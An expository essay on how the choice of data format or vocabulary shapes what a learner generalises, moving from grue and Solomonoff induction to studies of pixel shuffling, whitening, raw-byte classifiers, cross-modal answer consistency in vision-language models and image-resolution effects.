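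No representation-independent procedure can treat unrelated events as independent by default, which is a more damaging result in practice. Suppose a system has some information about how often men walk past a camera and none about how often it rains. A sensible default is to multiply the two probabilities to get the chance of a man walking past in the rain. Any procedure that always does this, including maximum entropy, must give different answers under some faithful changes of description.

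Halpern and Koller take their results as some support for the view that representation dependence is justified, because choosing a vocabulary expresses assumptions about the world. They also give a reason to be uncomfortable with it. Two agents with different sensors may both be able to describe the distance to a tree before either has observed anything. If their vocabularies alone determine their estimates, they will disagree about the distance, and either would have to change its estimate if it swapped sensors, for example from a camera to a radar, even before the new sensor had detected anything.

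Their compromise is to require invariance only under changes that someone considers reasonable. They would accept replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but not "red" with "sparrow". The procedure starts from a set of *priors*, the probability distributions that hold before any information arrives, and adjusts them as little as each new statement requires. It is invariant under a faithful mapping exactly when each prior for either description has a counterpart for the other that gives matching events the same probability.

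This explains what goes wrong with maximum entropy, which starts from equal probabilities for all states. Equal probabilities for the old states match equal probabilities for the new ones only if every old state splits into the same number of new states, but "colourful" splits into seven and "not colourful" into one. A better choice of priors is the set of all distributions in which separate attributes are independent. The procedure then still assumes independence by default, and it gives the same answers when someone refines one attribute or reorders the attributes.

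The condition on priors has the same form as the one on a learner's ranking of rules and involves the same trade-off. Each further change the designer wants to guard against adds priors to the set and weakens the conclusions, until the only conclusions left are those that follow from logic alone. The designer also has to know the changes in advance. Some changes to pictures, such as shifts and rotations, are easy to name, and engineers can build a network to handle them.

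### Green and grue

Calling some changes reasonable doesn't explain what makes them reasonable. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle, the "new riddle of induction", that makes this hard to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates it with emeralds. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis implies that any emerald first examined in 2030 will be blue.

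Whether a term's definition mentions a date depends on which terms the language starts with. In English, "grue" is defined with a date and "green" is not. Rudolf Carnap proposed that predictions should use only terms whose definitions don't refer to particular times or places, which would rule out "grue". But a thing is *bleen* if it is examined before 2030 and blue, or not examined before then and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to use a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen". The two languages are symmetric, so comparing their grammar or definitions can't show which terms are the right ones.

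A file format can do the same thing. Suppose each file records whether the picture dates from before 2030 and has a colour entry, 1 for a green stone and 0 for a blue one. A second format reverses the colour entry in every file from 2030 onwards. Either format can be converted into the other because both record the date. Suppose a learner prefers rules that ignore the date and is trained on emeralds from before 2030. It learns the rule "the colour entry is 1", which means "green" in the first format and "grue" in the second. The training files are identical in both formats, so the learner cannot tell from them which category it has learned.

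Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue and the ugly duckling as cases of one general theorem about how classification depends on language. Banning the word "grue" therefore achieves little. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) likewise argues that a solution must cover more than grue, because Goodman's real subject was which hypotheses science may extend to new cases.

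Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*: when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, prefer the one whose terms people have used in more successful predictions. This favours "green" over "grue". It describes what people do, but it isn't obvious why the history of a word should bear on the colour of the next emerald. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (Cambridge University Press, online 2022) argues that the theory doesn't solve the problem. The theory is also weak for a learner with a new camera, because no rule for the new format has a record yet, and carrying over an old rule's record requires knowing how to convert between the formats.

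Another reply is that green is a more natural property than grue. In his lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Speaks (2006) lists unnaturalness among the possible faults of "grue", along with its mention of a time and the way it is defined. The chemical elements are the usual example of natural categories, since each has a distinctive structure whether or not chemists know about it. If green things also share something that grue things don't, that fact makes the prediction using "green" better than the one using "grue".

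This may well be right about emeralds, but it helps a learner only if the learner's design or data favours the natural property. In the second file format, the rule for "green" is the more complicated one. "Man" is also a less clear case than gold, because the age at which a boy becomes a man is largely set by convention.

### Description length

One could try to rank rules without relying on anyone's vocabulary, by the length of the computer program each rule needs. A *universal machine* is a computer or programming language that can run every possible program, given enough time and memory. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K_U(h) of a rule h is the length in bits of the shortest program that carries out h on a universal machine U. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction, gives each rule a prior weight of about 2^(−K_U(h)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

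The choice of machine changes the length of a rule's shortest program by only a bounded amount. By the *invariance theorem*, any two universal machines U and V have a constant c such that K_U(h) and K_V(h) differ by at most c for every rule h. This is because U can run any program for V by first loading an interpreter, a program of fixed length that translates V's instructions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that changing the machine also changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant.

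A simplified case shows where this second constant comes from. The learner predicts each new example by a weighted vote of all the remaining rules, then discards every rule that was wrong. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight is removed. The weights initially add up to at most 1, and the true rule always keeps its weight of 2^(−K_U(h)). The vote can therefore be wrong at most K_U(h) times, and switching to another machine raises this limit by at most c.

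The same weighting also works fairly well on the kind of problem where maximum entropy fails. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of ravens. The chance that most ravens are black is 1/2 if all divisions into black and non-black are equally likely, but only 1/4 if all divisions into black, coloured and white are equally likely. No ordinary prior density avoids this dependence on grouping for every possible grouping, but the treatise reports that Solomonoff's prior approximately does. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) has a similar result for changes of scale, such as recording the square of a quantity instead of the quantity. For simple changes, the prior stays the same up to a constant factor.

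The grue problem can also arise in Solomonoff's theory. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents the theory as a promising solution to the problem of induction, but notes that the grue hypothesis becomes the simpler one when "grue" and "bleen" are the basic terms. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes "gruesome" machines on which a row of zeros that later turns into ones has a shorter program than one that continues as zeros. Without a principled reason to reject such machines, the theory gives no reason to expect another zero.

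Suppose the program for "green" takes 20 bits on one machine and the program for "grue" takes 40, because it has to include the date. On a machine with "grue" built in, the figures are reversed. The odds are then 2²⁰ to 1, about a million to one, for "green" on the first machine and for "grue" on the second. A thousand green emeralds from before 2030 don't change either set of odds, because both rules predicted every one.

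All versions of Solomonoff's prior eventually converge on the same predictions, so defenders of the theory reply that the differences disappear with enough data. But the amount of data needed can be large. An interpreter of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so the theorem permits up to 8,000 additional errors, more than a set of 5,000 labelled photographs could contain. The actual number may be far lower, but the theorem guarantees nothing for a data set of that size.

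Label errors slow convergence. Suppose two rules for "man" disagree about one picture in a hundred, perhaps because one of them includes mannequins, and nine in ten labels on those pictures support the right rule. Each of those labels changes the odds between the rules by a factor of 9, usually in the right direction, for an average gain of about 2.5 bits. If the machine's initial odds favour the wrong rule by 8,000 bits, making them even takes about 3,150 pictures on which the rules disagree, or about 315,000 labelled pictures in all.

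*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one simple reference machine. People could still write programs in any language and run them through interpreters, and the constants would stay small. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* considers a similar requirement, that any acceptable machine have a short interpreter on a reference machine, and objects that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Agreement would be useful because it would make everyone's predictions consistent, but if everyone chose a gruesome machine, they would all make the same wrong predictions about emeralds.

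Systems that act lack even the limited guarantee. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's weighting to choose its actions, and that a bad choice of machine can have drastic consequences. A system that only predicts eventually sees the correct answer, but one that chooses its own actions may never walk around the figure in the shop window, and so never find out that the figure is a mannequin.

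Switching between real file formats affects description length much less than switching to a gruesome machine. Turning a negative back into the original takes one subtraction per pixel, so the shortest rule for "man" in negatives can be only slightly longer than the one for ordinary photographs. A learner that ranked rules by description length would be almost unaffected by the change. But engineers can't build such a learner, because no program can calculate the shortest description in general, and the learners they do build may rank rules quite differently.

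Encryption is an extreme example. Suppose that software encrypts every photograph with the same 128-bit key. A short program can reverse this, since it needs only a standard decryption routine and the key. The category "man" therefore has almost as short a description in the encrypted pictures as in the originals. But to learn the category from labelled examples, a system would in effect have to break the cipher.

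## What happens when the information is unchanged but its format is not

Most changes of format are milder than encryption, and some have no effect on learning. If a change of format loses no information about the scene, any difference in the answers must come from the learner. Such changes are therefore a fairly clean test of whether format affects which category a system learns.

### Shuffled pixels

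Suppose we shuffle the 1,024 pixels of every small grey picture, using the same random order each time. The results look like noise to a person, but a *fully connected* network, in which each unit of the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel, learns from them just as well as from the originals.

Training starts from random weights, which usually have the same distribution for every pixel. Shuffling the weights to match the shuffled pixels therefore gives an equally likely starting point. If one network trains on the original pictures from the original weights, and another trains on the shuffled pictures from the shuffled weights, every training step matches and the two networks end up giving the same answer for every scene. Two actual runs may differ, but no more than two runs on the original pictures would.

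Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) prove a more general result in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. It covers networks with a fully connected first layer whose starting weights are *isotropic*, meaning that they favour no direction in the input space. The networks train by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

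Let X be a matrix whose columns are the training pictures, and let W be the weights of the first layer, so that the layer's output is Z = WX. One training step changes W by −ηGXᵀ, where η is the step size and G is the gradient of the error with respect to Z. This changes Z by −ηGXᵀX. The pictures enter this formula only through K = XᵀX, which holds the dot product of each pair of pictures, meaning the sum of the products of their values at each pixel. New pictures affect the trained network's answers only through the same kind of product.

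A shuffle changes the order in which the terms are added but not their sum, so K stays the same. A rotation of the input space also leaves K unchanged. It replaces each pixel value with a weighted mix of all the pixel values but preserves every length and angle.

Storing the pictures as negatives changes K. Two black pictures have a product of 0, but their negatives are white, so each pixel contributes 255 × 255 = 65,025. But if the software first subtracts 127.5 from every pixel value, taking the negative only reverses the signs, and the product of two reversed values is the same as before. A routine step in preparing the data can therefore determine whether this re-encoding affects the network.

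The shuffle does affect a *convolutional* network. Its first layer slides a filter of perhaps 3 by 3 pixels across the picture, so each unit receives only nine neighbouring values. In an ordinary photograph, these might show the edge of a sleeve. After the shuffle, two pixels that were adjacent have only about a 0.4% chance of still being neighbours, and the nine values come from unrelated parts of the scene. The network's preference for local patterns, which helps it with ordinary photographs, now hinders it.

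Because the fully connected network is insensitive to rotation, it can't favour rules that use only a few pixels. If the right answer depends on a single pixel, then after a rotation it depends on a mix of all of them, and the network has to treat these as the same problem. In 2004 the computer scientist Andrew Ng proved that, in the worst case, the number of examples such a learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs, even if only one input matters. He compared this with logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty favours rules that ignore most inputs, and the number of examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Going from 1,024 numbers per picture to 150,528 multiplies the number of inputs by 147 but its logarithm by only about 1.7.

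### Whitened pictures

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. *Whitening* is a linear transformation that removes these correlations and makes the data vary equally in every direction. Engineers use it because it often speeds up training. Anyone who keeps the transformation matrix can recover the original pictures, and in one common version the whitened pictures keep their spatial structure.

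Unlike a shuffle, whitening changes K. Suppose software whitens 1,000 grey pictures of 1,024 pixels each, training and test pictures together. As long as no picture is a weighted mix of the others, each now has a product of 1 with itself and 0 with every other picture. By this measure, a picture of a man is no more similar to a picture of another man than to a picture of a lamp post, the same result as Watanabe's count of shared classes. Wadia and colleagues prove that the network's answers for the test pictures then contain no information about the correct labels.

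Engineers more often compute the conversion from the training pictures alone. The network can then still classify new pictures to some extent, because a new picture can have different products with different training pictures. The effect also shrinks as the training set grows. By Wadia and colleagues' formulas, with 2,000 pictures of 1,024 pixels, everything in the inputs that can influence the network's answers fits into about 1.52 million numbers before whitening and at most 1.00 million after it. With 100,000 pictures, the reduction is only about 0.5%.

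Linear models show why the loss matters even when there are more pictures than pixels. Whitening doesn't change the answers of a linear model fully trained with squared error. But engineers often stop training early, when performance on a separate set of pictures is best. If the weights start at zero, their component along a given direction in the data reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of its final value after time t, where λ is larger if the data vary more in that direction. With λ = 5 for one direction and 0.1 for another, the fractions at t = 1 are 99% and 10%. After whitening, λ is 1 for both, and both fractions are 63%.

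Suppose the direction with the large variation helps identify men and the other is mostly noise. In the original format, the model learns the useful direction first, and training can stop before the model fits the noise. In the whitened format, it learns both at the same speed. Which rules the model favors depends partly on which ones it learns first, and the format can change that order. Changing the training method can have the same effect. *Second-order* methods, which use the curvature of the error to choose each step, are sometimes equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on whitened data.

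The proofs apply only to networks with a fully connected first layer and isotropic starting weights, but Wadia and colleagues report that whitening also harmed convolutional networks in their experiments. They found that carefully tuned second-order training, which applies the correction only partly, can improve results on new data.

### Raw file bytes

For most image classifiers, software first decodes the file's bytes into a grid of pixels, so the classifier gets the same input whether the picture was stored as a PNG or a TIFF. This decoding is the conversion p from earlier, and it works because engineers know the file formats.

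In *Bytes Are All You Need*, Horton, Mehta and colleagues (2023) removed the decoder. Their classifier, ByteFormer, receives the file's bytes in order. A filter combines each run of up to 32 neighbouring bytes, and a *transformer*, a network that compares the parts of its input with one another, processes the results in short overlapping stretches. The researchers trained a separate network for each format on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

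| Format | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| TIFF, uncompressed | 77.33% |
| Plain list of pixels, with each pixel's three colour values together | 77.06% |
| PNG, uncompressed | 74.94% |
| Plain list with all red values first, then green, then blue | 74.65% |
| JPEG, highest quality setting | 65.92% |

The first four formats hold exactly the same pictures. The two plain lists differ only in the order of their numbers, but their results differ by 2.41 percentage points. PNG stores differences between neighbouring values instead of the values themselves, which lowered accuracy by about as much. These effects are small, and some of the difference may be due to chance in training, since there is only one result for each format. The network still did better with three of these formats than a comparable transformer did with decoded pixels (74.35% in the researchers' own version), and about as well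 with the fourth.

The JPEG result is harder to interpret because JPEG discards some detail even at its highest quality setting. JPEG bytes are also harder to use because the meaning of each one depends on its neighbours, whereas in a TIFF file the value 255 always means that one colour of one pixel is at its brightest. The filter size gives some idea of how much of the loss comes from the learner. With JPEG files at quality 60, shortening the filter from 32 bytes to 4 raised accuracy from 31.80% to 62.52%. The quality-100 files are nearly six times as long, but the best result with them was only about three points higher, so the learner's design made far more difference than the discarded detail.

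Horton and colleagues also rearranged the bytes of JPEG files, both in training and in testing.

| Order of the bytes | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60.81% |
| Reversed | 61.23% |
| Second half moved to the front | 60.97% |
| The same fixed shuffle within every block of 1,024 bytes | 18.14% |
| Every 1,024th byte placed together | 5.64% |
| A new random shuffle each time | 3.06% |

Only the last of these destroys information. The fixed shuffle within blocks, the byte version of the shuffled pixels, cut the number of correct answers by more than two thirds. The first two rearrangements keep nearly all neighbouring bytes together and did not lower accuracy. ByteFormer therefore behaves like a convolutional network, as expected from its short filter and short stretches.

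These figures compare networks trained on different formats, so they don't show what a trained network does when the format changes. Horton and colleagues say that a new format requires either converting the files or training another network. They also trained one network on both photographs and sound recordings. With the two collections balanced, it scored 76.64% on the photographs, almost as much as the network trained on photographs alone. But the photographs and recordings had no categories in common, so the network never had to recognize the same category in both formats.

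Networks with similar accuracy can also disagree about individual photographs. The TIFF and PNG networks could in principle both be right on as few as 52% of them. Measuring the actual overlap requires comparing the two networks' answers photograph by photograph.

### The same question as text and as an image

Text can also be given to a language model in different formats. Software called a tokeniser splits the text into units, or *tokens*, from a fixed list, and the model receives the number of each token. The tokeniser might split "mannequin" into "mann" and "equin", or into "man", "ne" and "quin". If every piece is on the list, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to split the word's nine letters. The pieces always join to form the same word, so a different split is a re-encoding. But the tokeniser normally chooses one split, and the model has mostly trained on that one. An unusual split gives the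 model an unfamiliar series of numbers, which may include the number for "man".

A *vision-language model* takes both text and images. It cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into an embedding that it processes alongside the text tokens. The same sentence can therefore enter the model as text or as a picture of text. If the picture is legible, each version can be worked out from the other.

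van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, used this to build a test called REST. They gave 15 models each question in three formats: as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture with one part in each form. The questions came from three existing collections, which cover general knowledge, school science and arithmetic, and from a new set of 150 algebra puzzles that no model could have encountered in training. Each model also had to copy out the text in the image, and the main scores cover only the questions that it copied correctly.

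The *Render-Equivalence Rate* is the share of questions for which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong, in all three formats. The *Cross-Modality Failure Rate* is the share of questions solved in at least one format that the model fails in at least one other. If a model solves 80 of 100 questions in every format, 10 in only one or two formats and 10 in none, its failure rate is 10/90, or about 11%.

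Agreement ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Even GPT-5-mini failed in at least one format on 8.7% of the questions it solved in another. Misreading explains little of this inconsistency, because including the questions the models copied wrongly hardly changed the scores.

The lowest scores mostly reflect weak models. A program that guesses at random among four options gives the same answer all three times in 1/16 of cases, or 6.25%. It gets at least one answer right in 37 of 64 cases, and in 36 of those 37 it doesn't get all three right, a failure rate of 97.3%. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's failure rate was 98.0%. If a model has no stable answer in any format, we can't tell whether changing the format alters its answers.

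At the top of the range, some of the disagreement also looks like chance. GPT-5-mini copied 149 of the 150 algebra puzzles correctly. On these, its accuracy was 98.7% as text, 97.3% as an image and 95.3% in the mixture, or 2, 4 and 7 errors. These 13 errors fell on 12 different puzzles (8.1%), so it failed only one puzzle in more than one format. If certain puzzles were hard for the model, one would expect more repeat failures. Users can't turn off the randomness in its answers, so asking the same question three times as text would probably produce some disagreement too.

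Format clearly affected other models. Phi-3.5 answered 61.1% of the general knowledge questions correctly when they were presented as text but only 32.5% when they were presented as images. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 79.4% of the arithmetic questions correctly as text and 50.5% as images. Phi-4 solved 85.9% of the arithmetic questions in at least one format but only 36.7% in all three. Most models did best with text, although Phi-4 did slightly better with images on the algebra puzzles.

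Telling the models to copy out the text before solving the question did not help consistently, which suggests that extracting the words was not the only trouble. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on the algebra puzzles by 10.1 points but lowered the small DeepSeek model's accuracy on general knowledge by 13.1. Increasing model size made little difference. InternVL3's agreement rose from 78.4% to 80.8% when its parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, increased from 14 to 78 billion. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

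A harder version, REST+, presents each question as text and as ten images with different fonts, resolutions and colours. InternVL3-14B had the highest agreement, at 72.1%, while GPT-5-mini fell to 67.6%. Much of a drop like this comes from requiring the same answer across all eleven versions. If a model had an independent 3% chance of departing from its usual answer on each version, it would give the same answer to all eleven only about 72% of the time.

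van Sprang and colleagues found no clear effect of font, but most models seemed to do better with red or yellow text than with black. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 89.9% with yellow text and 80.4% with blue. However, each question appeared in only one colour, so each colour was tested on a different set of about 180 questions. Some of the difference may come from the questions.

### Distances between embeddings

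Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that a model can read a question correctly and still answer it differently when the format changes because its embeddings of text and images lie in different regions. They also suggest that models whose text and image embeddings are more similar are more consistent. They tested this on the open models with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the words for the objects in them. For each photograph, they found the word whose embedding pointed in the most similar direction and counted how often it was the right word. Models that scored higher on this matching test also tended to give more consistent answers on REST.

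This is only a correlation across models, and general ability could explain it. A better model may match more photographs to the right words and also make fewer mistakes in every format. Models that scored high on a general test of images and text also tended to do well on REST.

The matching test doesn't directly measure the distance between the two regions, either. Suppose each photograph's embedding equals its word's embedding plus a component that is the same for every photograph and at right angles to all the word embeddings. The two regions could then be arbitrarily far apart, and the right word would still be the closest match every time. So the correlation is better evidence that individual photographs need to match their words than that the regions need to be close together.

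Cho and Park (2026) provide a more direct test in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*. An *omni model* takes sound as well as text and images. They asked three such models each question twice, once with a sound recording and once with an image, with four possible answers. The two answers differed for between 23% and 70% of the questions, depending on the model and the type of question. Random guesses would differ 75% of the time.

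Cho and Park then examined each model's internal state at the point where it chose its answer. A simple classifier could tell from this state, almost without error, whether the input had been sound or an image, so the two formats occupied different regions. Another classifier used the states for both formats to identify the questions that the model answered differently in each, and was right in 66% to 73% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Subtracting the average difference between the sound and image states changed this accuracy by at most 0.3 points, whereas it should have lowered it if the constant distance between the regions caused the disagreement.

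The useful information therefore varied from question to question. It may have reflected only difficulty, since hard or ambiguous questions are more likely to get two different answers. When Cho and Park shifted the internal state along the directions this classifier used, the models' answers hardly changed.

They also found three directions that encode the chosen answer. For questions on which the two formats originally agreed, a large shift along these directions in one format produced disagreement in 77% to 100% of cases. The same shift in both formats did so in only 5% to 25%. This confirms that the models used these directions to answer, but little more, since two matching answers will differ if only one changes. Small shifts in one format produced no more disagreement than small shifts in both. The experiment doesn't show why the two answers sometimes differ without any intervention.

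The study is evidence against a constant gap between formats as the explanation, at least for these three models. It is weaker evidence about REST because it compares sound with images, which are different measurements from different sensors. One of them may contain poorer evidence for the answer.

### Recognising chess pieces

REST shows more about reasoning than about categories. One of its questions concerns the hobbies of 54 students, and the word "students" appears in every format, so the model never has to classify a figure in a photograph as a student. If the answer changes between formats, the model may still be applying the category consistently but making an arithmetic mistake. The ImageNet experiment involves objects, but it compares embeddings rather than answers.

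A smaller experiment by van Sprang and colleagues comes closer to testing categories. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about chess positions, such as whether the white bishop can capture a black pawn in one move. They presented each position as a photograph of a real board, a computer-drawn diagram and text. The photograph contains details that the text leaves out, such as lighting, but these don't affect the answer.

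GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% of the questions correctly from text, 94.0% from diagrams and 61.5% from photographs. Guessing would give about 50%. The text already names each piece, and a diagram uses the same symbol for every white pawn. Only the photograph requires the model to recognise pawns whose appearance changes with the angle and the light. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had its larger drop between text and diagrams, from 85.3% to 69.4%, and scored 64.9% on photographs.

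The researchers also asked about the contents of the board to check that the models had understood the position. They report that GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three formats for 77.5% of questions. That figure can't cover the same questions as the accuracies, because with 61.5% correct from photographs and only 3.6% wrong from text, all three answers could agree on at most 65.1%. The 77.5% probably covers only the positions that the model had read correctly. If so, much of GPT-5-mini's difficulty with the photographs was in recognising the pieces or their squares, before any reasoning about the moves.

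## What happens when image resolution changes

Resizing an image changes a network's input even though the object is the same, as does a change in angle or lighting. Shrinking an image removes detail, so a classifier may do worse simply because it has less information. But shrinking also changes how the network processes the remaining detail. Enlarging an image with software adds no detail and removes almost none, so any change in the classifier's answer must come from how the network processes the larger image.

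### How size affects a network

A man who is 20 pixels tall in a 32 by 32 pixel picture is 140 pixels tall at 224 by 224. A convolutional network's filters are applied to every part of a picture, so it can recognise a shape in different places, but nothing in its design makes it recognise the same shape at another size. A 3 by 3 pixel filter might cover the man's whole head in the small picture and part of an eyebrow in the large one. The network has to learn from examples what men look like at each size.

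Changing the resolution also changes the numbers inside the network. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, computes 2,048 features at each position of a coarse grid and then averages each feature over the grid. The grid is 7 by 7 for an image 224 pixels wide and 2 by 2 for one 64 pixels wide. If half of the values were zero, independently of one another, an average of four values would be zero about 6% of the time, and an average of 49 almost never would be. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, found that 29.8% of the averages were zero at 64 pixels and 0.5% at 224. Both figures are higher than in the example, presumably because neighbouring positions tend to be zero together. The share of averages above 2 was also higher at 64 pixels, at 11.9% compared with 1.2% at 224. The last layer, which turns these averages into a category,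 therefore receives numbers outside the range it trained on.

Fine patterns can turn into false ones. Suppose a pattern of light and dark repeats 5 times across a picture, and a camera records its brightness at 8 evenly spaced points. A pattern that repeats only 3 times gives exactly the same readings:

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cycles | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
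| 3 cycles | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

From one point to the next, the first pattern advances by 5/8 of a cycle, or 225 degrees, and the second by 3/8, or 135 degrees. At point n the two angles add up to n full turns, so their cosines are equal. The two patterns therefore have the same value at every point, which engineers call *aliasing*. In general, a cosine pattern with f cycles has the same values at N evenly spaced points as one with N − f cycles.

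Suppose the wall behind the man has 20 pairs of stripes across the picture. If software shrinks the picture from 224 to 32 pixels wide by keeping every seventh pixel, the wall will seem to have 12 pairs, an error called aliasing. Averaging each block of seven pixels instead weakens the false stripes to about half their strength, and a stronger blur would remove them along with the real ones. Networks also shrink their internal grids by moving their filters several pixels at a time. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Zhang that connects aliasing at this step to networks' sensitivity to small shifts.

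A network can also lose fine patterns that the image file contains. *ResVision* (2026), a preprint from the AllSpark team, tracked striped patterns through the image encoder of the vision-language model Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next. When the stripes repeated more than twice within the area of one token, swapping the dark and light stripes clearly changed the output of the encoder's first step but made almost no difference to the final tokens.

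A vision-language model's patches are often 14 or 16 pixels wide, so resizing the image even slightly moves parts of the man into different patches. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tested InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B on coloured grids whose cells were not a whole number of patches wide, so the overlap between patches and cells changed across the picture. With patches of 14 pixels and cells of 16, for example, the edges line up only once every 112 pixels. The models' errors formed bands that matched the changes in overlap.

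Some vision-language models also divide a large picture into tiles and encode each one separately. They can't use half a tile, so the division changes abruptly at certain picture sizes. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a one-pixel difference in height changed the number of tiles from four to two, and MiniCPM-V-4.5 went from answering a question correctly to answering it wrongly.

### One classifier at many sizes

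The analysis of object size and internal statistics comes from Touvron and colleagues. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs at several sizes and tested each version at several other sizes. The table gives the percentage of photographs classified correctly.

| Test width in pixels | Trained at 64 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2 | 48.3 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
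| 128 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 65.4 | 48.0 |
| 224 | 55.3 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 288 | 42.4 | 73.8 | 78.4 | 75.2 |
| 384 | 23.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| 448 | 13.0 | 65.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |

The network trained at 224 pixels did best when tested at 288, because the software prepares photographs differently for training and testing. In training, it cuts out a random part of each photograph, covering between about 8% and 100% of the area, and resizes it to 224 by 224. This gets more variety out of the same photographs. In testing, it shrinks the whole photograph until the shorter side is about 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224.

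A man half as tall as a square photograph is 128 pixels tall in testing. In training he is 112 pixels tall if the software uses the whole photograph, but 224 if it cuts out a square half as wide. Touvron and colleagues calculate that objects in testing are on average about 0.80 times as large as in training. Increasing the test image size from 224 to 280 pixels (224 divided by 0.80) would offset this difference, and 280 is close to the best size they tested. Beyond that, accuracy falls again because objects are larger than they usually were in training and the network's internal averages drift further from their old range.

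A second experiment supports this explanation. Touvron and colleagues trained the network on crops of a fixed size, which removes most of the difference between training and testing. Its accuracy then peaked at 256 pixels, only 0.6 points above its score at 224, compared with 1.4 points before. Accuracy also fell faster at larger sizes, to 71.7% at 384, so training on random crops had made the network more accurate across a wider range of sizes.

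One correction starts by choosing a larger image size for testing, so that objects look about as large as they did in training. Engineers then *fine-tune* the network, or train it a little further, on the original photographs at the new size. They adjust only the last layer and the step, just before the averaging, that rescales each feature to a standard range, and they leave all the filters unchanged.

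After this correction, the network trained at 224 pixels reached 79.0% accuracy at 384, compared with 78.2% for the network trained at 384 from the start. Its training took 151.5 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 348.5 for the other network. A simpler correction, which only rescaled the averages to match their old distribution, did not improve accuracy, probably because it treated all 2,048 features alike.

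Stronger networks gain less from correcting for the difference between training and test resolution. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy: FixEfficientNet* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2020) applied the correction to a later family of networks. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.2% for the smallest network but only from 88.4% to 88.5% for the largest, and the paper notes that repeated training runs also differ by about 0.1 points.

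The table also helps to separate lost information from poor processing. When the pictures shrank from 224 to 64 pixels, the accuracy of the network trained at 224 fell by 47.6 points, to 29.4%. But the network trained at 64 classified 63.2% of the same small pictures correctly, so they contain enough detail for at least that score. Lost detail can therefore explain at most 13.8 points of the drop, and the other 33.8 come from how the first network processes small pictures. Fine-tuning that network's last layers raised its accuracy at 64 pixels only to 41.7%, so much of the problem is probably in the earlier layers.

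The network trained at 64 pixels scored 13.0% when tested at 448 pixels. The larger pictures contain everything in the smaller ones, so none of this failure is due to missing information. Shrinking the pictures back to 64 pixels before classifying them would restore the old score.

When Touvron and colleagues increased the test image size one pixel at a time, accuracy fluctuated and dropped just after multiples of 32, where the model's internal grid changes size.

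### Recognising objects in shrunken pictures

*LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of plain object recognition, covering 66 networks and 15 image datasets. The networks come from ten families dating from 2021 to 2024. Each network picks the category whose phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", has the embedding that best matches the picture's.

They shrank the pictures and then enlarged them again to the size each network expects. Objects therefore covered as many pixels as before, but with less detail. These are the average scores of one network, EVA-02-CLIP-B/16:

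| Width after shrinking | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 224 (original) | 69.6% |
| 128 | 68.8% |
| 64 | 65.2% |
| 32 | 53.5% |
| 16 | 28.1% |

At 64 pixels, this network lost only 4.4 points, while the ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels lost 47.6. The two drops are not directly comparable because the networks and pictures differ, but the contrast fits the earlier finding that small pictures hurt the ResNet mainly because of how it processes them. At 16 pixels, lost detail is probably a much larger part of the problem.

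We can infer little from the averages about a broad category such as "man", because several of the collections require fine distinctions, such as between breeds of pet or models of aircraft. Pathak and colleagues report that many of the wrong answers were reasonable, such as when a network confused a vulture with a bald eagle. A network that can't tell two birds apart may still recognise both as birds, just as people could still name most objects at 32 by 32 pixels.

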